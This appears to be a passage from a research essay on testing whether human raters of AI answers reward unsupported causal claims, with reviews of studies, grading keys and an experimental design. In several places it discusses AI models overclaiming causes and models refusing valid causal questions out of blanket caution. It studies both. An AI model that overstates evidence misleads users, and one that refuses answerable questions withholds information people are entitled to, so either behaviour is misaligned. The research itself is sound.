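Prior beliefs explain much of why readers find a causal claim reasonable. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, gave 92 people 56 pairs of things without any data and asked how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 chose 1, and for alcohol and liver disorders, 85 chose 4 or 5. Another 229 people then answered the same questions next to charts of invented data, which showed associations ranging from none to very strong.

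Both prior belief and the association on the chart raised the ratings. Wang and colleagues (2024) report a regression that can be used to predict ratings for a line chart showing no association. The predicted rating is 2.0 for a pair that people had doubted (a prior rating of 2.0) and 3.0, the middle of the scale, for a pair they had found fairly believable (3.7). The second case resembles a null contingency with a plausible story attached, and the reader still sees a cause. But participants were asked how much one thing will cause the other, not what the chart showed, so those who relied on their general knowledge were following instructions.

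Changing only a chart's labels makes it easier to see how prior beliefs affect what people read into it. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) prepared nine scatter plots that people could read as either a trend or clusters, and gave each plot several sets of labels. Sixty people took part online and described what they saw. Explicitly causal words such as "causes" or "leads to" appeared in 34 per cent of responses when the labels included a pair with a widely accepted causal link, and in fewer than 3 per cent when all the links were implausible. For one plot, some people said that more horsepower makes cars expensive, but the responses contained no obvious causal language when the same points were labelled as savings and credit risk.

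Prior belief also determined which variable readers took to be the cause. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, everyone who inferred a cause chose the variable on the horizontal axis. But when Wang and colleagues (2026) put blood pressure on that axis and alcohol consumption on the vertical one, participants still described alcohol as influencing blood pressure. A reader with a firm belief about the direction of causation may not consider the reverse.

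Interviews with ten more people suggest how readers become less critical of claims that fit their beliefs. When a pattern agreed with what they believed, they accepted it and filled in details, such as that the most expensive cars in the plot might be race cars. When it conflicted with their beliefs, they looked for confounders, unusual samples or a shortage of data. One was shocked that people with more savings appeared to be worse credit risks, and suggested that such people make riskier investments. All ten had taken relevant courses or worked with data, and each reacted in both ways, depending on the chart.

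These participants knew what a confounder was but mostly raised the possibility of one when they already doubted the conclusion. The sample is tiny and Wang and colleagues (2026) call their findings preliminary, but the pattern agrees with the question-answering study, where people objected to silly answers but not to sensible ones. If raters behave the same way, testing them with an implausible claim, such as that ice cream sales cause shark attacks, would make them look more careful than they are.

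Better-educated raters might judge causal claims more accurately, but the evidence is mixed. Perrin (2024) studied 200 people's responses to ordinary science reports, such as excerpts from CNN's health coverage, and found that more numerate people showed fewer biases in judgement. In Xiong and colleagues' first experiment, people with more education gave slightly lower causal ratings, but in the last experiment they gave slightly higher ones.

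### Explanations that sound like causes

AI answers usually give reasons as well as conclusions, and even accurate reasons can mislead. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) examined counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in the input would have changed an AI system's prediction. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. Another group also read explanations, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI.

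A sentence like this describes only the system. It can be true even if office plants have no effect on anyone's pay, because a system can make predictions from correlations alone. All groups considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment. For each factor, they rated from 0 to 100 whether people with it would have higher salaries, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his own.

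In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups. But their belief in how well the factors predicted salary was no stronger than that of people who saw only the prediction. So the explanations changed what participants thought would work without changing what they thought was correlated with salary. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, and it did not appear for the degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people would have recommended anyway.

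Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a corrective note saying that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Among people who read the explanations, the note reduced recommendations to about the level of people who saw only a prediction. It made no detectable difference in the other groups.

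This correction seems to have worked better than the warning in the question-answering study. The correction had its own page and named the exact mistake that the explanations could lead to, and participants saw a reminder before the questions about each factor. Any of these features could explain the difference, but so could the task, because most people are willing to give up the idea that buying an office plant will get them a pay rise.

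An AI can also write an argument for a wrong answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one argument for and one against both the correct answer and a wrong answer. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

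Without an argument, correct answers had an average rating of about 4.2 and wrong ones 2.4. A supporting argument raised the average for wrong answers to 2.8 but lowered it for correct ones to 3.9, which shrank the gap by more than 40 per cent. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs one. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants, so the comparison between ratings with and without arguments is less secure. But within the new study, people who read an argument for a wrong answer rated it almost a point higher than people who read an argument against it. The length of the argument made little difference.

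The sentence about inflammation in the clinic answer is similar to these arguments because it describes how the pill could help but adds no evidence that it does. The arguments swayed people even on everyday questions, which they can check against their own experience. People have less to check a medical mechanism against, although Palta and colleagues tested no medical or statistical claims.

### From agreement to preference

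A reader who accepts a plausible causal claim may be reasoning well, because such claims are often true. Smoking causes lung cancer, even if a particular chart about it contains random numbers. Much of the agreement in these experiments could therefore reflect knowledge of the world, and it would be wrong to count all of it as error.

Prior knowledge cannot explain readers' agreement with a causal claim when the supposed cause is unnamed. At the end of the question-answering study, participants saw a plot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X" and rated how far they agreed that the plot implied X was a factor behind Mississippi's high child mortality. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement was positive in all four groups, ranging from 1.02 among people who had seen the warnings to 1.88. Of the 200 participants, 46 per cent agreed and gave the correlation itself as the reason,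 while 8.5 per cent objected that correlation is not causation. The charts with lettered variables also received high causal ratings. Participants may partly have been agreeing out of habit with whatever a survey states, and neither study tested for this by including a statement that denied the cause.

It is harder to infer a preference between two answers from agreement, because none of these experiments asked people to choose between a causal answer and a cautious one. Where Xiong and colleagues used lettered variables, average agreement was higher with the correlation statement than with the causal one for every number of groups. If raters picked the answer they agreed with more, they would pick the correlation statement. But that statement leaves open whether there is a cause, whereas a cautious answer says that the data cannot establish one, which might disappoint a rater who wanted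 an explanation.

A direct comparison might also help the cautious answer, because the rater sees the objection. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer together, ratings of wrong answers ended up at 2.3, about where they had started. But ratings of correct answers fell to 3.5, so seeing both arguments did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

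Jessica Hullman's *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* describes the task that comes closest to a choice. She and two colleagues showed people charts of treatment and disease and asked them to divide 100 votes between two causal explanations of the data. They compared the votes with the probabilities from a Bayesian calculation. With every type of chart, people adjusted their votes only weakly to the evidence. They also paid too little attention to the number of patients, and their votes leaned towards one explanation even when the data favoured neither.

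In a harder version, participants had to judge whether a gene was a confounder. Of those who described their method informatively, about 80 per cent described one that should have been adequate, so Hullman doubts that the poor results came from not knowing what to look for. Participants responded somewhat better to data that counted against a treatment effect. That is mildly encouraging for the clinic example, where a cautious answer mentions the untreated patients who recovered. But the participants were voting for the more probable explanation, while a rater's choice also depends on tone, length and apparent usefulness.

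Wording could affect which of two answers a reader prefers. Readers take "C causes E" to mean a stronger link than "C can cause E", but they don't necessarily find the stronger claim more attractive. Fradera (2017) reports that researchers studying causal and correlational wording in news headlines found no evidence that exaggeration led people to read or share science stories more. Choosing what to read differs from comparing two answers to one's own question, but the result does not support the idea that readers generally favour the stronger causal claim.

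## Deciding what the data support before anyone rates

A rater who agrees with a causal claim is mistaken only if the claim goes beyond the evidence. Researchers have to decide whether it does before anyone rates, because otherwise they may judge the answers by how sensible they sound, as many readers do. To test whether raters reward unsupported claims, they need an answer key that records whether each answer claims too much, too little or about the right amount. The same key can later help to check the policy.

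The key should grade the evidence and the wording separately. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, did this for 50 health studies widely shared on social media. Reviewers rated each study's strength of causal inference on five levels and its causal language on three. They then decided whether the language was too weak, accurate or too strong.

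Comparing two texts takes less work than grading the evidence. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counted a press release as exaggerated if it made a direct causal claim and the original paper's conclusion was only correlational. Software can do this for thousands of press releases, but the comparison misses those that repeat a paper's own overstatement. Haber and colleagues' reviewers thought that a third of the academic papers used overly strong language, so comparing texts is a poor substitute for grading the evidence.

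### What each kind of evidence permits

The grade depends largely on why some patients took the pill and others did not. In a randomised trial, chance decides who is given the pill. In a natural experiment, an outside event divides people roughly at random, for example when a late delivery leaves one of two similar clinics without the pill for a month.

| Evidence | What an answer may assert | What goes too far |
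|---|---|---|
| Null contingency | Patients recovered equally often with and without the pill, so the records give no sign that it helps. | The pill works. The pill is useless. |
| Bare correlation | Patients who took the pill recovered more often, but the records do not show why. | The pill raised the recovery rate. |
| Correlation with a known confounder | The treated patients were less ill to begin with, which could explain the gap. | The pill raised the recovery rate. |
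| Effect before its supposed cause | The pill did not cause these recoveries, which came before it. | The pill never works. |
| Natural experiment | The pill probably raised the recovery rate, if the two clinics' patients were otherwise alike. | The same claim without the condition. |
| Large, sound randomised trial | The pill raised the recovery rate in patients like these. | The pill will help people with other illnesses. |

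Only the fourth kind of evidence justifies a flat denial, and only for the recoveries in question.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer list, with 5,147 test cases for AI models that cover ten traps and eight valid designs. One trap is regression to the mean: people often seek treatment when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. One valid design is a strict cutoff for treatment, which makes people just above and just below it comparable. Another design on the list is a known mechanism combined with a dose response, in which larger doses go with larger effects. That is more debatable, because patients who take more of a pill may differ in other ways from those who take less. A key for raters should favour designs that few experts would dispute.

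The same data set can need different grades for different claims. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes 49 pairs of questions in which the evidence is identical word for word and only the question changes. The evidence may favour a claim, challenge it, leave it unresolved or concern a different question. A sound trial in adults, for example, may provide little evidence about children.

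### Why ΔP cannot be the key

It would be convenient to compute the verdict from the recovery rates. The following records show why that fails.

| | Took the pill | Did not take the pill | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 16 of 20 recovered (80%) | 0 |
| Severe cases | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) | 24 of 80 recovered (30%) | 0 |
| All patients | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) | 40 of 100 recovered (40%) | 0.30 |

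The overall difference is too large to put down to chance, since a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 43 percentage points. But it comes entirely from the mix of patients. Mild cases made up 80 per cent of the treated group and 20 per cent of the untreated group:

treated: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70

untreated: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40

If both groups had been half mild and half severe, like the 200 patients as a whole, 55 per cent of each group would have recovered. The records therefore support the statement that patients of similar severity recovered equally often with and without the pill. They don't prove that the pill is useless, because the adjusted difference of zero is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

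Now suppose a trial had assigned the pill at random, each group had similar shares of mild and severe cases, and 70 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recovered. The bottom row would be the same, ΔP would still be 0.30, and the claim that the pill raised the recovery rate would be sound.

ΔP can also hide an effect. Suppose that doctors gave the pill mainly to severe cases. Among mild cases, 19 of 20 treated patients and 52 of 80 untreated patients recovered, so ΔP is 0.30. Among severe cases, 36 of 80 treated patients and 3 of 20 untreated patients recovered, so ΔP is again 0.30. But 55 of 100 patients recovered in both the treated and untreated groups, so the overall ΔP is 0.

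Splitting the patients by severity can also be wrong. If a trial had assigned the pill at random and staff had recorded severity a week later, the pill might have turned severe cases into mild ones. The table's eight numbers for mild and severe cases would then be consistent with a real benefit of 30 points, which the split would hide. A test item therefore has to state how patients came to take the pill and when staff recorded their severity.

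### Grading the wording

Yu and colleagues sort statements into four categories. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) applies the same categories to headlines that AI models wrote about spurious correlations.

| Category | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational | "linked to", "associated with" | Taking the pill is linked to recovery. |
| Conditional causal | "may" or "might" with a causal verb | The pill may speed up recovery. |
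| Direct causal | "increases", "leads to", "reduces" | The pill speeds up recovery. |
| No claim | No relationship mentioned | Clinic reviews 200 patient records. |

Coding rules differ between studies, so researchers need to set theirs in advance. Yu and colleagues classify claims that pair "can" with a causal verb as direct causal. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) merges conditional causal claims with correlational ones because general readers often have trouble telling them apart. *PubMedCausal* (2026) leaves out claims with "may" and denials of a cause.

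For the clinic's records, the claim that "the pill does not work" also goes beyond a null contingency. Yu and colleagues code a denial of causation as causal, so their categories group it with the claim that the pill works. An older seven-level scale in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* has a level for statements of no relationship, and a key for raters should have one too.

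The four categories also do not include causal caution. "The records cannot show whether the pill helps" would probably count as no claim, as would a headline that only announces a review. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, uses a scale from 0 to 3 that does include it. The examples below refer to the confounded records.

| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
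| 0 | Asserts a cause without reservation | The pill works, so the clinic should adopt it. |
| 1 | Adds only a general reservation | The pill seems to work, but please consider this carefully. |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | Most treated patients had mild cases, which could explain the gap. |
| 3 | Explains what comparison or experiment is missing | To learn what the pill does, the clinic would need to assign it at random. |

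Okumura counts an answer as maintaining caution only if it scores 2 or more, and polite wording does not make up for a lower score. Similarly, Geng and colleagues give no credit for a general reservation such as "more research is needed" by itself. A model that declines to endorse a cause must name the problem and say what information would resolve it.

The caution scale needs two additions before it can help to score raters. It was made for correlations, and its examples of good reasons are confounders, reverse causation and the like. For a null contingency, the right reason is that untreated patients recovered just as often, and the key should count this as a specific reason. The scale should also require that an alternative explanation fit the data. At present, an answer could score 2 for suggesting that recovery led patients to take the pill, even if the records show that everyone took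 it while still ill.

Long answers are harder to classify because their sentences often fall into different categories. Yu and colleagues excluded single statements that mixed categories. Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, looked for papers whose causal language was inconsistent. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* treats a whole conclusion as causal if any sentence in it is. That rule suits an answer that mentions a confounder and then concludes that the pill works anyway, as long as graders don't count as causal a sentence that mentions a causal claim only to reject it.

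Advice can imply a cause without containing a causal verb. "Patients should start taking the pill" makes little sense unless the pill has an effect. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* reports that recommendations in diabetes guidelines often imply stronger causation than the statements meant to support them. The key should therefore record advice separately, as *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* does with four levels from no advice to explicit advice to the public.

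### How far graders agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of matching grades and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among more than two. On either measure, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the four categories, Carro and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 among three annotators on a first set of headlines and 0.83 on a second. Yu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 between two annotators on 200 sentences.

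The Cohen's kappa of 0.786 for the caution scale is weaker evidence. It measures agreement between Okumura and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on 50 responses that the same model had written. Their scores matched 90 per cent of the time, but all 50 responses came from a condition in which most answers scored 0 or 1, so chance alone would have produced about 53 per cent agreement. The comparison provides little evidence about whether graders can tell a 2 from a 3, and it doesn't test whether two people would agree.

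Agreement was much lower when Haber and colleagues' reviewers judged whole studies. Pairs of reviewers gave the same grade 58 per cent of the time for the evidence and 47 per cent for the academic papers' language. If the reviewers used each level about as often as the final reviews did, they would agree by chance 38 per cent of the time in both cases, so kappa is roughly 0.3 for evidence and 0.15 for language. Most disagreements were by a single level, but this calculation counts them the same as larger ones. Even so, agreement was low for reviewers who had training in causal inference and each spent an estimated three to six hours on a study.

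Short sentences with obvious cue words are evidently easier to grade than long texts or real research. For a test of raters, researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the data sets themselves. If they specify that a coin flip decided who got the pill, the grade of the evidence follows from the design, not from an expert's impression. They can also have one group grade the evidence without seeing the answers and another grade the wording of the answers without seeing the data, so a plausible answer cannot influence the evidence grade.

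### True and supported

Whether particular evidence supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) check only for support when they assess AI answers to medical questions. They give an AI judge only the question, one sentence of the answer and the quotations cited for that sentence. The judge decides whether the quotations support the sentence fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it, so a correct sentence fails if its quotations are irrelevant.

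In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) labels medical claims independently for truth and strength of evidence. The claims include 395 practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them, which he records as false but with strong earlier evidence. He assigned most of the strong grades by a general rule, so the list doesn't establish how good the evidence for each practice was. But it illustrates why an answer key cannot use today's medical consensus to judge what an earlier data set supported.

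Raters are more likely to have trouble with the opposite case, a true claim that the data do not show. For example, an answer that cites Xiong and colleagues' chart of random points as proof that smoking causes lung cancer makes a causal claim that the chart does not support. An answer is fine if it attributes the conclusion to other research and adds that the chart alone could not show it. Graders therefore need to record whether an answer claims that "these data show" a cause or only that the cause exists.

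Outside knowledge can legitimately change the verdict in either direction. If the records leave out severity, a doctor may still know that it affects recovery and suspect a confounder. If doctors knew that an illness never cleared up by itself, a few recoveries soon after a new treatment would be strong evidence even without a control group. Geng and colleagues avoid the issue by putting everything needed into each scenario. Using an invented pill also helps, because nobody can have heard that it works. But such items do not test whether raters use real knowledge well, so a separate set about familiar topics should state which outside evidence counts.

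Small samples call for weaker wording even when the design is sound. Suppose that in a randomised trial, seven of ten treated patients and four of ten untreated patients recover. ΔP is again 0.30. But if the pill did nothing, about 37 per cent of such trials with 11 recoveries in total would still show a gap at least this large in either direction. With 70 and 40 recoveries in groups of 100, the figure is below one in 10,000. The large trial supports "the pill raised the recovery rate", while the small one supports only "the pill may help, but the trial is too small to tell".

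Some items will divide experts however carefully the researchers write them. Haber and colleagues gave each pair of reviews to a third reviewer, who made the final decision. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, used 454 cases for which the annotators reached full consensus on the label, but concedes that causal ambiguity in ordinary language is inherently subjective. Agreement after discussion can hide doubt, so it is safer to score raters mainly on items that experts graded alike before they talked. Disputed items can be reported separately with the split of opinion, since a rater who sides with four experts out of ten has not clearly made an error.

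### When caution is the mistake

If the answer key counts only overstatement as an error, a rater who always prefers the cautious answer will get a perfect score without reading the data. A policy trained on those choices could learn to refuse every causal question, including those that can be answered from a good trial.

Chang scores separately how often an AI model accepts valid causal claims and how often it rejects invalid ones, and also measures justified abstention. One model rejected 96 per cent of the invalid claims in one set but accepted only 40 per cent of the valid ones. Its high score on invalid claims came at least partly from a response bias, a general reluctance to accept causes, so the score overstates how well the model distinguishes valid claims from invalid ones.

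Earlier work on exaggeration also treats understatement as an error. Haber and colleagues' reviewers could mark language as too weak, and *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) has a label for press releases that downplay a finding. Both errors are especially hard for software to detect when one text makes a direct causal claim and the other makes a conditional one.

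In the large randomised trial, "healthier patients may have chosen the pill" would score 2 on the caution scale, but it is wrong because patients did not choose their treatment. "Taking the pill was associated with recovery" is true but leaves out the causal conclusion, which is the main thing the trial established. An answer that states this conclusion should still get full marks if it adds limits that come from the trial itself, such as that the benefit might be anywhere from about 17 to 43 points or that the trial included no children.

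## Designing a test of the raters

Once a team has an answer key, it can test whether raters reward unsupported causal claims. No published study appears to have asked people to choose between a causal and a correlational answer while changing only the evidence. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* collected ratings of single answers and had no supported claims for comparison. In *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) did ask people to choose, but the options were diagrams of how four variables affect one another, and participants' payment depended on their choice.

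### The same answers with different evidence

Suppose a rater reads that 70 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, compared with 40 of 100 who did not take it. The rater also reads one sentence about how patients came to take the pill, then sees two answers to the question of whether the pill works. The team builds everything the rater reads from the parts below, which are invented examples.

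| Part | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A random draw decided which patients got the pill. | Patients decided for themselves whether to take the pill. |
| Claim | Taking the pill raised these patients' chance of recovery. | More of the patients who took the pill recovered. |
| Last sentence | All these figures come from one clinic and one year. | This is only one clinic, so please treat it cautiously. |

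Each answer opens with one of the claims, gives the two recovery rates in the same words and ends with one of the closing sentences. The two versions in each row have the same number of words. According to the answer key, the causal answer is better when a random draw assigned the patients, and the correlational answer is better when patients decided for themselves.

Both answers stay the same word for word across the two versions, so only the evidence sentence or chance can explain a change in raters' choices. Matching the answers in length, fluency, detail and tone still matters because these can affect how often raters choose the causal answer overall. If the causal answer were longer, it might win most pairs for its length, and the team would mistake this for a preference for causal explanations.

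Earlier studies, including *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research* (Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke, 2015), have compared descriptions of experimental and non-experimental research. According to *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, every report in one such study stated whether its procedure could rule out alternative explanations, so the results may overestimate people's ability to avoid the error. The evidence sentence should therefore describe how patients came to take the pill and leave the rater to work out whether that rules out alternative explanations.

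The last sentence of each answer varies the hedging separately from the claim. If only the correlational answer expressed doubt, nobody could tell whether raters disliked the doubt or preferred a causal claim. Each answer can be hedged or not, which gives four combinations, and using two kinds of evidence gives eight conditions. The discussion in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* describes a full crossing of this kind as the ideal experiment, but notes that more conditions reduce the chance of detecting any one effect.

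The hedge has to be vague because it must be equally true of both kinds of evidence. A specific reason, such as a confounder, would fit only the observational data. The vague hedge would score only 1 on the caution scale that Okumura uses. The team can test specific reasons in a separate set of pairs, but that set cannot measure discrimination.

Another set of pairs should test null contingencies, in which patients recover equally often with and without treatment. Raters need no knowledge of confounders to judge these pairs. In every scenario, a random draw decides who gets the pill, and 80 of the 100 treated patients recover. In one version 50 of the 100 untreated patients recover, and in the other 80 do. One answer cites the 80 treated patients and concludes that the pill helped, while the other says that one cannot tell this from the figures. Raters who fail this set have not compared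 the two groups. Those who pass it but fail the main pairs can compare recovery rates but do not see why the method of assignment matters.

A workable main test has 20 scenarios, each in two versions, one with a random draw and one without. Each rater sees every scenario once, ten in each version, and a second group gets the opposite arrangement. The team rotates the hedges across scenarios and randomises the order of the pairs and the side on which each answer appears. About ten unrelated pairs, on cooking or travel for example, make the purpose harder to guess.

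Half of the scenarios should be about harm, for instance a food additive and an illness, because raters may prefer causal answers about benefits for being good news. "The pill raised the chance of recovery" is better news than a bare comparison of recovery rates. In a sample of the US general population, Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that more than 40 per cent of people followed the interpretation with the highest promised payoff. If raters prefer causal answers about benefits but not about harms, they are probably rewarding optimism.

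### What each choice costs

Pairs of answers suit the main test because developers mostly collect preferences that way. But a choice between two answers does not show whether the rater finds either acceptable. A second group of raters can accept or reject one answer at a time, although they will not see the alternative that might have made them doubt it. Scores from 0 to 100 seem more informative than either method, but Siegel, Allan and colleagues point out in *Applying Signal Detection Theory to Contingency Assessment* that such scores mix people's ability to discriminate with their response bias. Jessica Hullman also wonders how easily people can translate their degrees of belief into numbers that add up to 100.

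Most raters should see the data, because without it they can't tell a supported claim from an unsupported one. A plain table is enough. *Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021), the paper on which Hullman's essay is based, found that none of the four chart types made people more sensitive to the evidence than a table of numbers did.

Showing people data can help them judge a claim or mislead them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people the steps and results of an analysis raised the perceived accuracy of correct claims and lowered that of incorrect ones. But the scatter plots in the question-answering study made poor causal claims more acceptable. One likely reason is that people could check a claim against the steps of the analysis, whereas a plot of a correlation cannot show whether one variable causes the other.

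A smaller group should choose between the same answers without the table or the evidence sentence, to show how attractive the causal wording is by itself. Ambuehl and Thysen made a similar comparison in one experiment, with the data available in some problems and hidden in others. They estimated that 38 per cent of students effectively used the more difficult correlations. A different method with other students gave 37 per cent.

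Time limits make a test more like piecework, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people in the United States to judge 32 news headlines, half of them true. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent with a limit of six seconds per headline and 72.7 per cent without one. Discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under the limit, while the general tendency to call headlines false barely changed. Six seconds would be far too short for reading a table and two answers. A better design would leave the main group untimed, record how long they take, and give another group the pace that the company's own raters have to keep.

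Whom to recruit depends on whose ratings the team wants to understand. When Ambuehl and Thysen tested university students, 37 per cent consistently chose the correct interpretation, but only 5 per cent of a US general-population sample did so on a shorter, simpler version. Changing the interface led the Americans to open the data charts more often but did not raise that share. Ambuehl and Thysen's task required people to work with conditional correlations, so the clinic's table should be easier for everyone, but a team that tests its own researchers will probably still underestimate how often raters make the error. Experts cost more, and a team would learn little from testing doctors if the company's raters are mostly laypeople.

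Plausible causes make the test realistic but let raters draw on what they already know. In a pilot for *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, participants who could see a variable's name used common sense to judge whether a plot implied a cause, so the researchers replaced the name with "Variable X". An invented pill limits the use of prior knowledge in a similar way and is easier to read about. Implausible causes do not solve the problem, because raters may reject them just for being silly.

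The team can vary plausibility by telling raters in advance that the pill contains an anti-inflammatory drug or, in the other version, only beetroot powder. It should leave the mechanism out of the causal answer. A trial can show that a pill works without showing that it works by reducing inflammation, so an answer that gave the mechanism would make an unsupported claim even if the pill was assigned at random. Added explanations also seem to be persuasive. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports an experiment in an online data analysis course that found this effect.

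The wording of the question matters too. Asking raters "Which answer is better?" resembles ordinary preference collection, but they may disagree about what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The question "Which answer do the data support?" has a correct reply, but raters would then know what to look for.

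The test should ask some raters whether the data support each explanation and others which explanation they prefer. Comparing the replies shows whether raters fail to notice an unsupported claim or notice it and reward it anyway. Each rater should answer only one question, because it could influence their reply to the other. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged one set of AI answers less human-like in 93.3 per cent of comparisons, yet preferred those answers in 60.4 per cent. The same people answered both questions in one interface, and the paper acknowledges that one question may have influenced replies to the other.

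A questionnaire about raters' values would be cheaper than observing their choices, but it is a poor substitute. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found no reliable link between how important people said safety was and how much they rewarded cautious wording in AI responses. The estimate was imprecise, so a modest link may exist.

The user's request should stay the same throughout. Okumura compared AI models' replies to two kinds of request. One gave a statistic and asked whether it demonstrated causation, and the other asked for practical help, for example with introducing AI in a company, without giving any figures. These requests differ in both their purpose and the available evidence. Raters may well want a firmer answer for someone who has to make a decision, but to test this, a team should change the purpose and keep the figures.

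### Reading choices between two answers

Suppose that raters choose the causal answer in 75 per cent of pairs when it is supported and in 65 per cent when it is not. These percentages are an illustration. Log-odds are a convenient scale for comparing them, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. For a share p,

L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

so L(0.75) is 1.10 and L(0.65) is 0.62. The difference measures the raters' discrimination, and the average measures their response bias, here a general liking for causal answers:

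discrimination = 1.10 − 0.62 = 0.48

response bias = (1.10 + 0.62)/2 = 0.86

A difference of 0.48 means the odds of choosing the causal answer are about 1.6 times as high when a trial supports it. Raters respond slightly to the evidence, but they still choose the unsupported claim almost two-thirds of the time, and a reward model would learn from those choices.

In perception studies, making people choose between two options usually removes response bias because the options differ only in which one is correct. Here, every pair contains one causal and one non-causal explanation, so a preference for causal explanations affects every choice. The team can separate this preference from raters' ability to discriminate only by comparing their choices under the two kinds of evidence.

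The table shows what different raters would produce. All of its percentages are invented.

| Rater | Chooses causal answer when supported | Chooses it when unsupported | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 4.39 | 0 |
| Always likes causes | 90% | 90% | 0 | 2.20 |
| Always likes caution | 10% | 10% | 0 | −2.20 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows evidence but leans towards causes | 97% | 50% | 3.48 | 1.74 |
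| The example above | 75% | 65% | 0.48 | 0.86 |

A test that used only observational data could not distinguish a careful rater from one who always prefers cautious explanations, and a test that used only trials could not distinguish a careful rater from one who always prefers causal explanations.

Raters may be biased towards caution, so the analysis should allow for errors in both directions. When the data in *Causal Support* favoured neither explanation, people should have given a treatment effect 50 of their 100 votes. With the table and most of the charts they gave it clearly fewer, by as much as 20 votes in one case. In the patient-records experiments, by contrast, people saw effects that were not there. People in *Causal Support* had to divide their votes between an effect and no effect, which may have made the possibility of no effect harder to overlook.

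Very different groups of raters can also produce the same averages. The result of 75 and 65 per cent could come from raters who all respond slightly to evidence, or from a group in which 10 per cent always choose correctly, 65 per cent always choose the causal answer and 25 per cent always choose the correlational one. Giving extra weight to the raters who choose correctly would help a great deal in the second group, but the first has no such raters to pick out. With 20 choices from each rater, the team can tell these cases apart by plotting each person's two percentages.

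Ambuehl and Thysen found a mixture of this kind. A model with three types of people had over 95 per cent of the predictive power of their full model with 111 types. One type identified the correct interpretation, another followed the most attractive promise, and the third chose whatever required the least spending.

A second group of raters can be asked which answer the data support, instead of which is better. Suppose, again as an illustration, that they choose the causal answer in 85 per cent of supported pairs and 30 per cent of unsupported ones. Discrimination would then be 2.58, more than five times as high as in the first group. Raters would mostly be able to recognise the unsupported claim but would reward it for some other reason, perhaps because it sounds more useful. If both groups chose the causal answer in 75 per cent of supported pairs and 65 per cent of unsupported ones, failure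 to recognise the unsupported claim would be the more likely explanation.

The effect of hedging should be analysed separately. If adding a vague hedge to the causal answer raises the share of unsupported pairs in which raters prefer it, say from 65 to 72 per cent, raters would be rewarding the appearance of caution, because the answer still claims that the pill worked. If the same hedge also makes raters choose the correlational answer more often, they simply like modest wording.

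### Judging one answer at a time

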